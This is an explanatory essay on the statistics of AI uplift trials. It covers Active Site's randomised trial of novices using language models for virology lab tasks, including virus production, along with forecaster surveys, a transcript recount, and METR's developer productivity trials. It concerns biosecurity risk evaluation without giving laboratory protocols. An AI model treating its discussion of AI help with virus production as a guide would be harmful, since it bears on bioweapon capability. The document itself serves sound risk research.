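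After the trial but before unblinding, the researchers also lowered the virus yield required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because the supplies they had given participants were too small to reach it reliably. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one. But the trial's base rate depends partly on the new threshold.

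Even the nine people who completed the core sequence did not carry out a real project from start to finish. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to acquire. The tasks were separate, so a mistake in assembling DNA did not spoil the virus production that followed, and the DNA task was simpler than usual. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because participants could not ask anyone for help, work at home or continue after eight weeks. METR says we don't yet know whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect.

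### The results

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.76 |
| Measuring liquids | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.75 |
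| Producing a virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.29 |

(The counts for single tasks come from the published percentages and ratios.)

The AI group did slightly worse on the primary outcome and better on four of the five tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers analysed everyone they had randomised.

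The cell culture result depends on who is included. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, generally at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it. Limiting the analysis to this group lowered the p-value from 0.059 to 0.025. Excluding people after randomisation can bias a comparison, as it could have in the Los Alamos pilot, but there is little sign of that here. The groups lost 12 and 13 people, and two of those excluded from each group had succeeded at growing cells.

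A better reason for caution about the cell culture result is that the researchers used a one-sided test and did not correct for the four secondary outcomes. As with OpenAI's five written tasks, a correction makes sense when someone claims that AI helped with one particular task, even though the researchers argued that each outcome reflects a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for four outcomes would set the significance threshold at 0.0125, which the cell culture result doesn't meet in either analysis.

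### How nine successes make a wide interval

The standard error of a risk ratio on the logarithmic scale is approximately

SE(ln RR) = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀),

where a and b are the numbers of successes with and without AI, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people. For the primary outcome, this gives

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65.

Dividing and multiplying the estimate by e^(1.96 × 0.65) ≈ 3.6 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 2.8. The researchers used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62.

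Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which depend only on the number of successes in each group. Adding participants would narrow the interval only if it produced more successes. If Active Site had tested 7,700 people with AI and 7,600 without it, and still only four and five had succeeded, the interval would have been slightly wider.

There were so few successes that two more in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result, as in the invented trial of 100 people.

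### The power calculation

The researchers expected far more successes. Their pilot work suggested these success rates:

| Task | Expected without AI | Observed without AI | Expected with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

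To get from the separate tasks to the whole sequence, the researchers assumed that success at growing cells and success at producing a virus had a correlation of 0.4. Without AI, the chance of succeeding at both was then

0.53 × 0.42 + 0.4 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) ≈ 32%,

and multiplying by the 58.5% for DNA assembly gives 18.8%. (The same calculation gives 39.4% for the AI group, a point lower than the paper's figure.)

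They planned a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold with 90% power. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) / (0.404 − 0.188)² ≈ 72.

A slightly more exact formula gives 75, the number in the paper. The researchers aimed for 160 people in total to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

The trial had about the planned number of people, but the control group succeeded about a third as often as planned. The pilot estimate for growing cells was almost right, but the other two were too high by a factor of more than three. If the success rates had matched the plan, the trial would have had about 45 full successes instead of nine, and the interval would have extended by a factor of about 1.7, instead of 3.6, on either side of the estimate.

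According to the paper, at the observed base rate the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (an increase from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (an increase to about 17%). These figures look somewhat optimistic. They are slightly higher than an ordinary test of proportions would give, and the researchers had switched to the stricter Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes. With Fisher's test, the power would be only about 23% and 58%.

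The researchers calculated power after the trial, taking only the base rate from their data and choosing the effect size themselves. This is a reasonable way to see what the trial could have detected. Calculating power after a trial has a bad reputation because people often use the effect the trial observed, and the result then only restates the p-value.

To explain why the AI group led on most single tasks but not on the core sequence, Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances of completing each one. That is true only if the tasks are independent. If they were, the observed rates would have produced about one full success in the control group and one or two in the AI group, but the control group had five and the AI group had four. In the control group,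 at least five of the nine people who produced a virus had also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole group.

So the same able people tended to succeed at everything, which means the primary outcome mostly measures how a small, skilled minority did. AI could have helped the average participant considerably without producing any more full successes.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast the trial's result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

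| Source of the estimate | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Power of this trial if the estimate were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot work | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 90% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 76% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 45% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 36% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | – |

(The power figures below the first row are calculations for a one-sided test of proportions. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.)

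Even if the median forecast had been right, a trial this size would have had less than 80% power, and 90% power would have required about 118 people in each group. If the superforecasters had been right, the trial would have missed a doubling of the success rate more than half the time. Nobody, including people who do this kind of work professionally, knew the base rate well enough to choose a sample size with confidence.

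The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, but this finding is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists and their differences from the other forecasters were not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for the forecasts without AI and 0.065 for those with it). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

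*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 66 projects with both forecasts and results. It found that forecasters overestimated effects on average, although their average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Researchers who plan a trial around expert predictions will therefore tend to recruit too few people.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

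Some of that change may not have come from the trial, because the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions by then, and people often move towards the group's view when they learn what it is. This may also explain some of the narrower range of opinion in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues partly credit to the trial.

Forecasters did think a different result would matter. If a 2026 repeat found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. But they didn't expect such a result. Their median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. If the true rate were 7%, the standard error in a group of 77 would be about 3 percentage points, so a repeat of the same size couldn't distinguish it from the 5.2% found in 2025.

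### Pooling the five tasks

Because the primary outcome had so few successes, the researchers also analysed all five tasks together. These had about 279 successes, 150 with AI and 129 without it. The researchers used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions to give a probability for each possible effect. They chose this analysis after seeing the results.

In outline, the model is

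log-odds of success for person i at task j = αⱼ + uᵢ + βⱼ × (1 with AI, 0 without).

Here αⱼ reflects how easy the task is, uᵢ is the person's general skill, and βⱼ is the effect of AI on that task. The model treats the five values of βⱼ as varying around a common average, so each task's estimate moves towards that average. The estimates for tasks with few successes, such as measuring RNA, move the most.

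For a new task similar to these five, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its prior assumptions are right.) The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The confidence interval for the primary outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence, but it applies to completing three tasks, while the credible interval applies to a typical single task.

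For the core sequence, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The observed ratio was 0.79, so the model used information from the other tasks to reverse the direction of the result. This may well be an improvement, since it makes little sense that AI would help with most tasks but hurt people's chances of completing them all. However, Active Site gives general readers the success rates of 5% and 7%, then immediately says that its "best estimate" of uplift lies between 0.69 and 2.4. That range appears to come from the model, and the interval based on the success rates alone is much wider.

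The pooled estimate is more trustworthy if the five tasks resemble each other. Measuring liquids was a warm-up that 78% of participants without AI completed, so its risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.29. Assembling DNA required participants to get correct sequences and materials from models that often gave wrong ones. Five tasks are too few to show how much AI's effect varies across kinds of work, so the prior assumptions affect the pooled estimate.

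The researchers chose this model by checking how well each candidate predicted data left out of the fit. Models that included each person's skill scored far better than models that did not, by more than 50 points, which fits the evidence that the same people kept succeeding. Combining information across tasks improved the score by less than 2 points compared with treating each task separately. The data therefore strongly support including individual skill, but provide little evidence on whether pooling the effects of AI across tasks is right.

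### Partial progress

Success or failure is a crude measure when most people fail, so the researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached each step in 21 of the 22 cases, all but the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 in its own summary.)

The steps are far from independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group with more people at the start will tend to lead all the way through. The same people also did all four tasks. If the steps were independent coin tosses, one group would lead on at least 21 of them by chance only about once in 180,000 trials, but using that figure would repeat, on a larger scale, the mistake Marcus made in treating OpenAI's five tasks as independent.

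The researchers handled this properly by using each person's furthest step as a single result. Their model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past any step in a task by the same factor:

log-odds of getting beyond step k = θₖ + β × (1 with AI, 0 without).

The probability that this factor was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. That is fairly good evidence that AI helped people get further, though not overwhelming for any one task. A constant factor is a doubtful assumption for DNA assembly, where the AI group led at every step except the last.

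Some of the early steps also required very little. Participants completed the first step by reporting that they had started the task, and in three tasks they completed the second by requesting any materials, right or wrong. Someone who requested the wrong materials because of a model's confident but incorrect answer would still have moved up the scale. In DNA assembly, participants with AI made their first request sooner than the others but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

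The researchers had registered one intermediate milestone for each of these four tasks in advance, which makes the milestones a fairer test.

| Task | Reached milestone without AI | Reached milestone with AI | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 64.5% | 75.3% | 0.10 |
| Assembling DNA | 23.7% | 28.6% | 0.31 |
| Producing a virus | 13.2% | 13.0% | 0.61 |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% | 18.2% | 0.08 |

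The AI group was ahead on three milestones and level on the fourth, and no difference was significant. For virus production, the step analysis replaced the registered milestone with an easier one, lowering the cut-off on the same measurement from 25% to 5%, and the AI group was ahead on the easier one. There may have been a good reason for the change, because 14 people in the AI group succeeded at the task but only 10 reached the registered milestone, which was supposed to come before success. But the AI group's consistent lead across the 22 steps depends partly on how the researchers defined those steps.

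### Time to completion

Before they knew which group each participant was in, the researchers planned to compare completion times, though they classed these comparisons as exploratory. They averaged the days each person took to succeed, counting anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial. For growing cells, the average was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without it, a difference of 6.0 days (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 11.1). Among people who succeeded, those with AI also typically needed three attempts, compared with four for those without it.

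This is probably the strongest single sign of uplift in the trial, and it shows why comparing completion times is useful when many people eventually finish. In the full analysis, the difference in success rates on the same task just missed significance, while the log-rank test on completion times gave a one-sided p-value of 0.012. This test was still one of several comparisons, and participants worked on tasks in parallel, so finishing one sooner could partly reflect what they chose to work on first.

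For the primary outcome, the method provided no more information than the nine successes do. The averages for the core sequence were 52.0 days with AI and 51.9 without it, with an interval for the difference from −1.3 to 1.5 days. The interval looks precise only because the calculation gives nearly everyone the same value, the full 53 days.

### How much people used AI

Participants with access to AI averaged 23 prompts a day, but the total text each received from the models over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The comparison between the groups therefore measures the effect of having access to AI. If using it more helped, the comparison would understate the effect on people who made full use of it.

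The researchers found no clear evidence that heavier users were more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only core task with enough successes for such an analysis. An increase of one standard deviation in use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. For uploading images, the multiplier was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52.

The paper takes this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use leads to better results, but the evidence is weak. The first interval includes a near-tripling of the odds. Participants also decided for themselves how much to use AI, so the comparison can mislead in either direction. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask questions, so heavy use may be a sign of trouble. To find out whether more or better use helps, researchers would have to randomise it, for instance by giving extra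 training to a randomly chosen half of the AI group.

The researchers also looked for subgroups that gained more from AI and found none. That too is a weak result, because detecting a difference between two effects takes far more people than detecting one effect. The clearest predictor of success was the score on a non-verbal reasoning test, with an increase of one standard deviation roughly doubling the odds. Participants took the test at the end of the trial, so the researchers could not have used it to balance the groups. A future trial could give it at the start and adjust for the scores.

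Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This might mean that novices needed to see techniques they could not learn from text, but *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) later found from the transcripts that the models often gave wrong advice.

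### "No large effect" and "uninformative"

Active Site concludes that the data give some confidence that AI did not have a large effect, but adds that one or two lucky participants could change the result. METR calls the result "very informative" because it surprised most forecasters and gave a baseline for what novices can do. The research paper says the low number of successes limits how informative the primary outcome is.

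These judgements are easier to reconcile when the difference in success rates is considered separately from their ratio. The low base rate reduced the standard error of the difference from the 7.2 percentage points implied by the plan to 3.8 points, but it more than doubled the standard error of the log ratio.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, which excludes the 22-point gain used in the power calculation, the 15-point gap between the forecasters' medians, and even the superforecasters' 8 points. The interval for the AI group's success rate alone is about 2% to 13%. The trial is therefore good evidence that access to mid-2025 models did not let a large share of novices complete these tasks in eight weeks.

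The trial is much less informative about the ratio of success rates. It excludes the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect worth detecting. But the forecasters' ratio of 2.25 is well within the interval, and so is a three-quarters cut in the success rate due to AI. The pooled analysis suggests that a cut that large is very unlikely, but it still allows for a doubling of the success rate.

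For estimating risk, the ratio between success rates often matters more than the difference. If 1,000 people were going to attempt something dangerous and 5% would succeed, an AI that doubled their chances would add 50 successes, even though the rate would rise by only 5 percentage points. So "no large effect" is a fair summary only if a doubling does not count as large.

The baseline is a useful contribution because earlier disagreement about it was so wide. The interval for the control group's success rate runs from about 3% to 14%, which excludes the virologists' median forecast of 30%. But this rate applies to eight weeks of work with free supplies, and more time would probably raise it. The paper warns against using the results as a worst-case estimate, partly because both the models and people's skill at using them will improve.

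Capability screens had flagged the models used in the trial. OpenAI's o3, for example, had outscored most virologists on questions in their own specialties. The trial shows that this score did not mean a typical novice with o3 could do the laboratory work, but nine successes are too few to tell whether o3 could double a novice's small chance of success.

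## What the transcripts of the Active Site trial showed afterwards

Active Site kept its participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND used these records to investigate why access to AI had made so little difference. Some readers of the trial had thought it confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, while others had thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

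Rodriguez and colleagues reconstructed participants' timelines and read their transcripts. They found that the models often gave wrong advice and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

### Recounting one step

The study looked closely at the first step of the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a library of 17 and a method for joining them before any laboratory work. Someone with the sequences can solve this at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues picked this step because everything later in the task depended on it, they expected a model with enough context to get it right, and the notebooks recorded what each person had done.

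In the original analysis, requesting the correct materials looked easy. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the trial's researchers coded 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed in the laboratory.

A request counted as correct if it included the right pieces, even if it also included wrong ones. Many participants asked for several pieces and then used the wrong combination. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded every participant by the pieces and method used in their last attempt.

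| People with AI access | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Right selection | 56 | 33 |
| Right selection and right method | – | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Failed at selection or method | 4 | 31 |
| Failed later | 44 | 17 |
| Apparent hands-on success rate | 12/56 = 21% | 12/29 = 41% |

The recoding moves failures from one stage to another without changing the total:

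(56/60) × (12/56) = (29/60) × (12/29) = 20%.

In the original coding, 92% of the failures among these 60 people came after the choice of materials. In the recoding, only 35% did.

The trial's primary result doesn't change either, because it counts only people who finished all three core tasks.

### Why 41% is an upper figure

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%", which is the rate among the 29 people who used the right pieces and method. They can't tell whether the other 31 would have failed at the bench anyway. Some probably would have, because the same people tended to succeed throughout the trial, and those who solved the sequence puzzle were probably better than average at the rest. If the 31 would have succeeded half as often as the 29, the rate for all 60 would be about 31%. The sample is also small, so even for people like the 29, the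 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

Using the last attempt adds some uncertainty. Participants could try as often as they liked, so someone might have started with the right pieces, failed at the bench, and switched to the wrong ones. The recoding would count that as a failure of selection. Someone else might have found the right pieces only in the final week, with too little time left to practise.

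Some of the 17 later failures may not have been failures of manual skill. To complete the task, participants had to make two products without errors and interpret the sequencing results themselves. According to the milestone results, 22 people with AI made at least one nearly correct product, while 12 completed the task. Any of the other ten who are among the 17 had already managed much of the bench work.

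A wrong choice in a notebook could come from wrong advice, but the participant might also have ignored a good answer or never given the model the sequences. The mid-2025 models also handled low-quality prompts badly, so some errors came from both the prompt and the model. The cause of an error matters little for measuring uplift, since the novice fails either way, but it matters more for predicting what a newer model would change.

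The recount also covers only people with AI, whereas uplift is the difference between people with AI and people without it. People without AI did slightly better on the DNA task. Wrong advice can explain why the models didn't help, but people using only a search engine had to solve the same puzzle and may have made just as many mistakes.

SecureBio had argued for a similar conclusion nine days earlier in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish basic laboratory skills, which they think a novice can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. Mak also co-wrote the transcript study. The trial partly supports this view, since most of the control group learned to measure liquids accurately and more than half grew cells. But few produced a virus, and the recount of the DNA task doesn't explain that.

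### How misclassification hides differences

Measuring intermediate steps is useful because, as Active Site points out, differences are easier to detect when success rates are near 50% than when hardly anyone succeeds. The original coding of this step missed that advantage because it put 93% of those who requested materials in the same category. After recoding, 55% had selected the right materials.

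In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends examining AI safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. The original code measured whether participants had asked for the right pieces, which supports a claim about what they had available but not about whether they knew which pieces to use.

The errors all went in one direction. The four people whom the researchers had coded as wrong did use the wrong pieces, but so did 23 of the 56 whom they had coded as right. Suppose a share p of a group truly chooses correctly, and the researchers wrongly code a share f of the others as correct. Then

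coded success rate = p + f(1 − p).

If f is the same in both groups, the coded difference between them is

(1 − f) × (true difference).

In the AI group, f was 23/27, or about 0.85. If f was equally high in the control group, a true difference of 20 percentage points between the groups would have appeared as a difference of 3 points. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. With this much misclassification, similar coded rates are weak evidence that the groups chose equally well.

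If f differs between the groups, the coding can also create a false difference. Suppose 55% of each group truly chose correctly, but f was 0.85 with AI and 0.70 without it, perhaps because people with AI asked for more pieces at once. The coded rates would be 93% and 87%. More participants would make this false difference look more convincing.

The trial's analysis of partial progress used the same code as one of its steps, and used similar codes for virus production and measuring RNA. This probably had a limited effect, because the analysis used only the furthest step each person reached. The code affected people who stopped after requesting materials, but anyone who submitted a product for sequencing had already passed that step, whether or not the product was correct.

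### What better advice might change

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared mid-2025 models with models from 2026. The 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes, and they did much better with low-quality prompts. The researchers suggest that uplift could be larger in a trial with newer models.

The recount allows a rough estimate of how many more people with AI would have completed the DNA task with correct advice. If everyone who requested materials had received correct advice and followed it, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group, for a risk ratio of about 1.8. If the 31 people who had gone wrong had succeeded only half as often as the others, about 18 people would have completed the task, for a ratio of 1.3.

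Even if all 77 people with AI had assembled the DNA correctly, at most 14 (18%) could have finished the core sequence, which was the primary outcome. Only 14 produced a virus, and that task did not depend on the DNA they had assembled. A larger gain would require better help with growing cells or producing the virus, as well as with DNA assembly.

Researchers can send the trial's old prompts to new models and grade the answers, which is quicker and cheaper than running another trial. According to the trial's paper, experts usually write benchmark questions in technical language, often with enough detail for a good answer. Novices' prompts leave out details and sometimes ask the wrong question. A screen built from novices' prompts might therefore predict uplift better than the Virology Capabilities Test does.

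But replaying prompts measures only how often the AI is right. As in the simple model of the Scale AI trial, uplift also depends on how often people follow its advice, and that would probably change if the advice were better. Participants lost some confidence in AI during the trial, and people who received better advice might have trusted it more. They might also have trusted it too much when it was wrong.

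Replaying whole conversations is harder still, because a participant's fifth message was often a reaction to the model's fourth answer. If the researchers keep the old answers, the new model has to work from the old model's mistakes. If they replace them, the participant's next message may no longer make sense. Opening prompts don't have this problem, but much of the help a novice needs comes later, when something has gone wrong.

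The prompts also came from a limited number of people. If 60 participants each supplied 20 prompts about this step, the design effect would make those 1,200 prompts less informative than 1,200 prompts from different people. And the published account of the study gives the correct selection, so future models may have the answer in their training data.

### A result with a date

The trial's estimate reflects a mix of models, because participants could switch between models or use several at once. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the text, Google's Gemini 2.5 for 32.6% and Anthropic's Claude for 25.7%. GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Most participants therefore had little time to benefit if either gave much better advice, and the trial can't separate the effect of either from those of the older models.

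The paper came out almost six months after the final session, and the transcript study followed eight and a half months later. By then, the advice participants had received was no longer typical of what a new user would get.

Other research on language models dates just as quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Queen and Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. Most had stopped holding or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. The study doesn't establish how long the results of uplift trials stay valid, because the findings it retested were about language models, and widely cited findings may be unusually striking or prompt fixes from developers.

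Automated screens also become outdated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. A developer can replace the easy questions and rerun the screen within days, whereas the result of a trial stays fixed.

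### Using an old trial as ground truth

Active Site ran its trial carefully, but the result does not measure the models people use now. The small effect found in 2025 therefore does not show that a 2026 model's high score on a screening test is a false alarm.

An old trial can still help to validate a screen if researchers compare its result with the scores of the models its participants used, in this case models from mid-2025. For a new screen, researchers would need to run those models again, which is possible only while developers keep them available. Extrapolation is a harder problem, because newer models score well above those in the trial, and even a reliable relationship between scores and uplift among the older models might not hold at higher scores.

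Some of the trial's other findings should stay useful for longer. The control group had no AI, so its success rates do not depend on which models were current, although search engines and online videos change too. The recount's estimate of hands-on success may also remain useful, since better advice about DNA sequences does not by itself improve anyone's manual skill. Researchers planning a new trial could use both figures to choose its size, treating 41% as an optimistic assumption.

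They could also record what participants use at each step, not just what they request. The notebooks allowed the recount more than a year later, but a code based on actual use would have shown during the original analysis that many participants were starting their laboratory work with the wrong materials.

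## METR's trials with programmers and researchers

Active Site's main result was based on nine full successes among 153 people. A programming trial can provide more information per participant, because a programmer can finish many tasks in a few weeks and each task has a completion time. METR has run three trials with programmers and researchers since 2025, and problems with the second led it to try a different design.

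### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, and the average task took two hours.

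The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

Like the people who answered Scale AI's written questions, each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancel out. To see how much this helps, imagine that METR had given AI to eight developers for all their tasks and withheld it from the other eight. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the effect would be about

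√[σ²_d × (1/8 + 1/8) + σ²_t × 4/246],

where σ_d is the standard deviation between developers and σ_t is the standard deviation between one developer's tasks. The published interval implies a standard error of 0.079 and a σ_t of roughly 0.62, if the tasks were independent. Suppose σ_d is 0.4, so that a typical developer is about 1.5 times faster or slower than average. The standard error would then be 0.21, and the interval would run from 22% faster to 81% slower. Matching the precision of the real trial would take about 120 developers.

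Tasks took 34% longer with AI before adjusting for the developers' forecasts and 19% longer after. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, because the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI condition. The developers were wrong about AI's effect but fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Adjusting for a measure with that correlation removes about 0.6² = 36% of the variance, which improves precision about as much as adding 50% more tasks.

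Even so, the interval is wide. An hour's work might take anywhere from 1 to 23 minutes longer with AI. The result is more than five standard errors from the 24% saving the developers expected, so the trial is good evidence against that forecast, but it doesn't estimate the size of the slowdown precisely.

The small sample of sixteen people also limits what the trial can show about developers in general. As in the Scale AI trial, giving each person more tasks does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from AI affecting people by different amounts. If the effect of AI varied between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, and the published interval did not allow for this, a corrected interval would run from 1% faster to 43% slower.

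*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates what a repeat of the trial might find if the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, a repeat could find that developers using AI take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability that AI slowed developers down on average is between 66% and 79%. The range is wide mostly because of the assumption about other settings, not because of METR's data, but it is still a reason not to apply a precise estimate from one group of experts to everyone else.

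### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

The interval for the new developers is narrower than in the first trial, but METR trusts the result less. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

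Randomisation cannot correct for this, because the developers removed those tasks before random assignment. Imagine 100 tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time by 60% on 30 of them and makes no difference to the other 70, so it saves 18% overall. If developers hold back 20 of the 30 tasks where AI helps, the measured saving will be only 7.5%, however many developers take part.

After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were less likely to finish the ones where they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the slowest of these tasks, the recorded times without AI will be too short, and the trial will underestimate how much AI helps. Developers also had trouble recording their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

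METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but treats the data as very weak evidence of how much larger. A comparison of the two trials also suggests a shift towards faster work with AI. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19 for all 16 developers in the first trial and 0.82 for the 10 who returned for the second. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for this change runs from a 5% drop to a 50% drop. But the 10 who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

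Researchers can survey people about how much AI helps them without having to withhold it from anyone. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median of 349 respondents reported that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the effect is this large. Developers in the first trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

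### The fixed-task pilot of November 2026

METR's report on the follow-up listed several other designs, including giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of that design. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model). Counting only active time should reduce the problems METR had recording hours in the follow-up.

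People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of active work. METR describes this as a 1.8-fold speed-up (8/4.4). It published the pilot as a research note, a format that gets less review than its full research posts.

The method converts a difference in results into a difference in time. Each group has a curve showing how much it has improved the script after each hour of work. The speed-up is eight hours divided by the time the Fable 5 curve takes to reach the Opus 4.6 curve's final level.

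The precision of such a ratio depends on how quickly results are still improving, as well as on the number of people. For illustration, suppose that each doubling of working time adds 10 points to a score, that individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that there are ten people in each group. (These are not the pilot's figures.) The standard error of the gap between the groups is

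10 × √(2/10) ≈ 4.5 points,

which corresponds to 0.45 of a doubling in time. A measured speed-up of 1.8 would have an interval from about 1.0 to 3.3. If each doubling of time added only 5 points, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 6.1. Once progress has nearly stopped, a small difference in results can look like a very large difference in time.

The ratio can also change with the length of the trial. Some users of the stronger model may find an improvement that nobody with the weaker model would find in a month, in which case no finite speed-up describes the gap. The pilot used only one task, so we cannot tell from it whether Fable 5 would give a similar advantage on other research. Measuring how much the advantage varies would require more tasks, because adding participants would only improve the estimate for this script.

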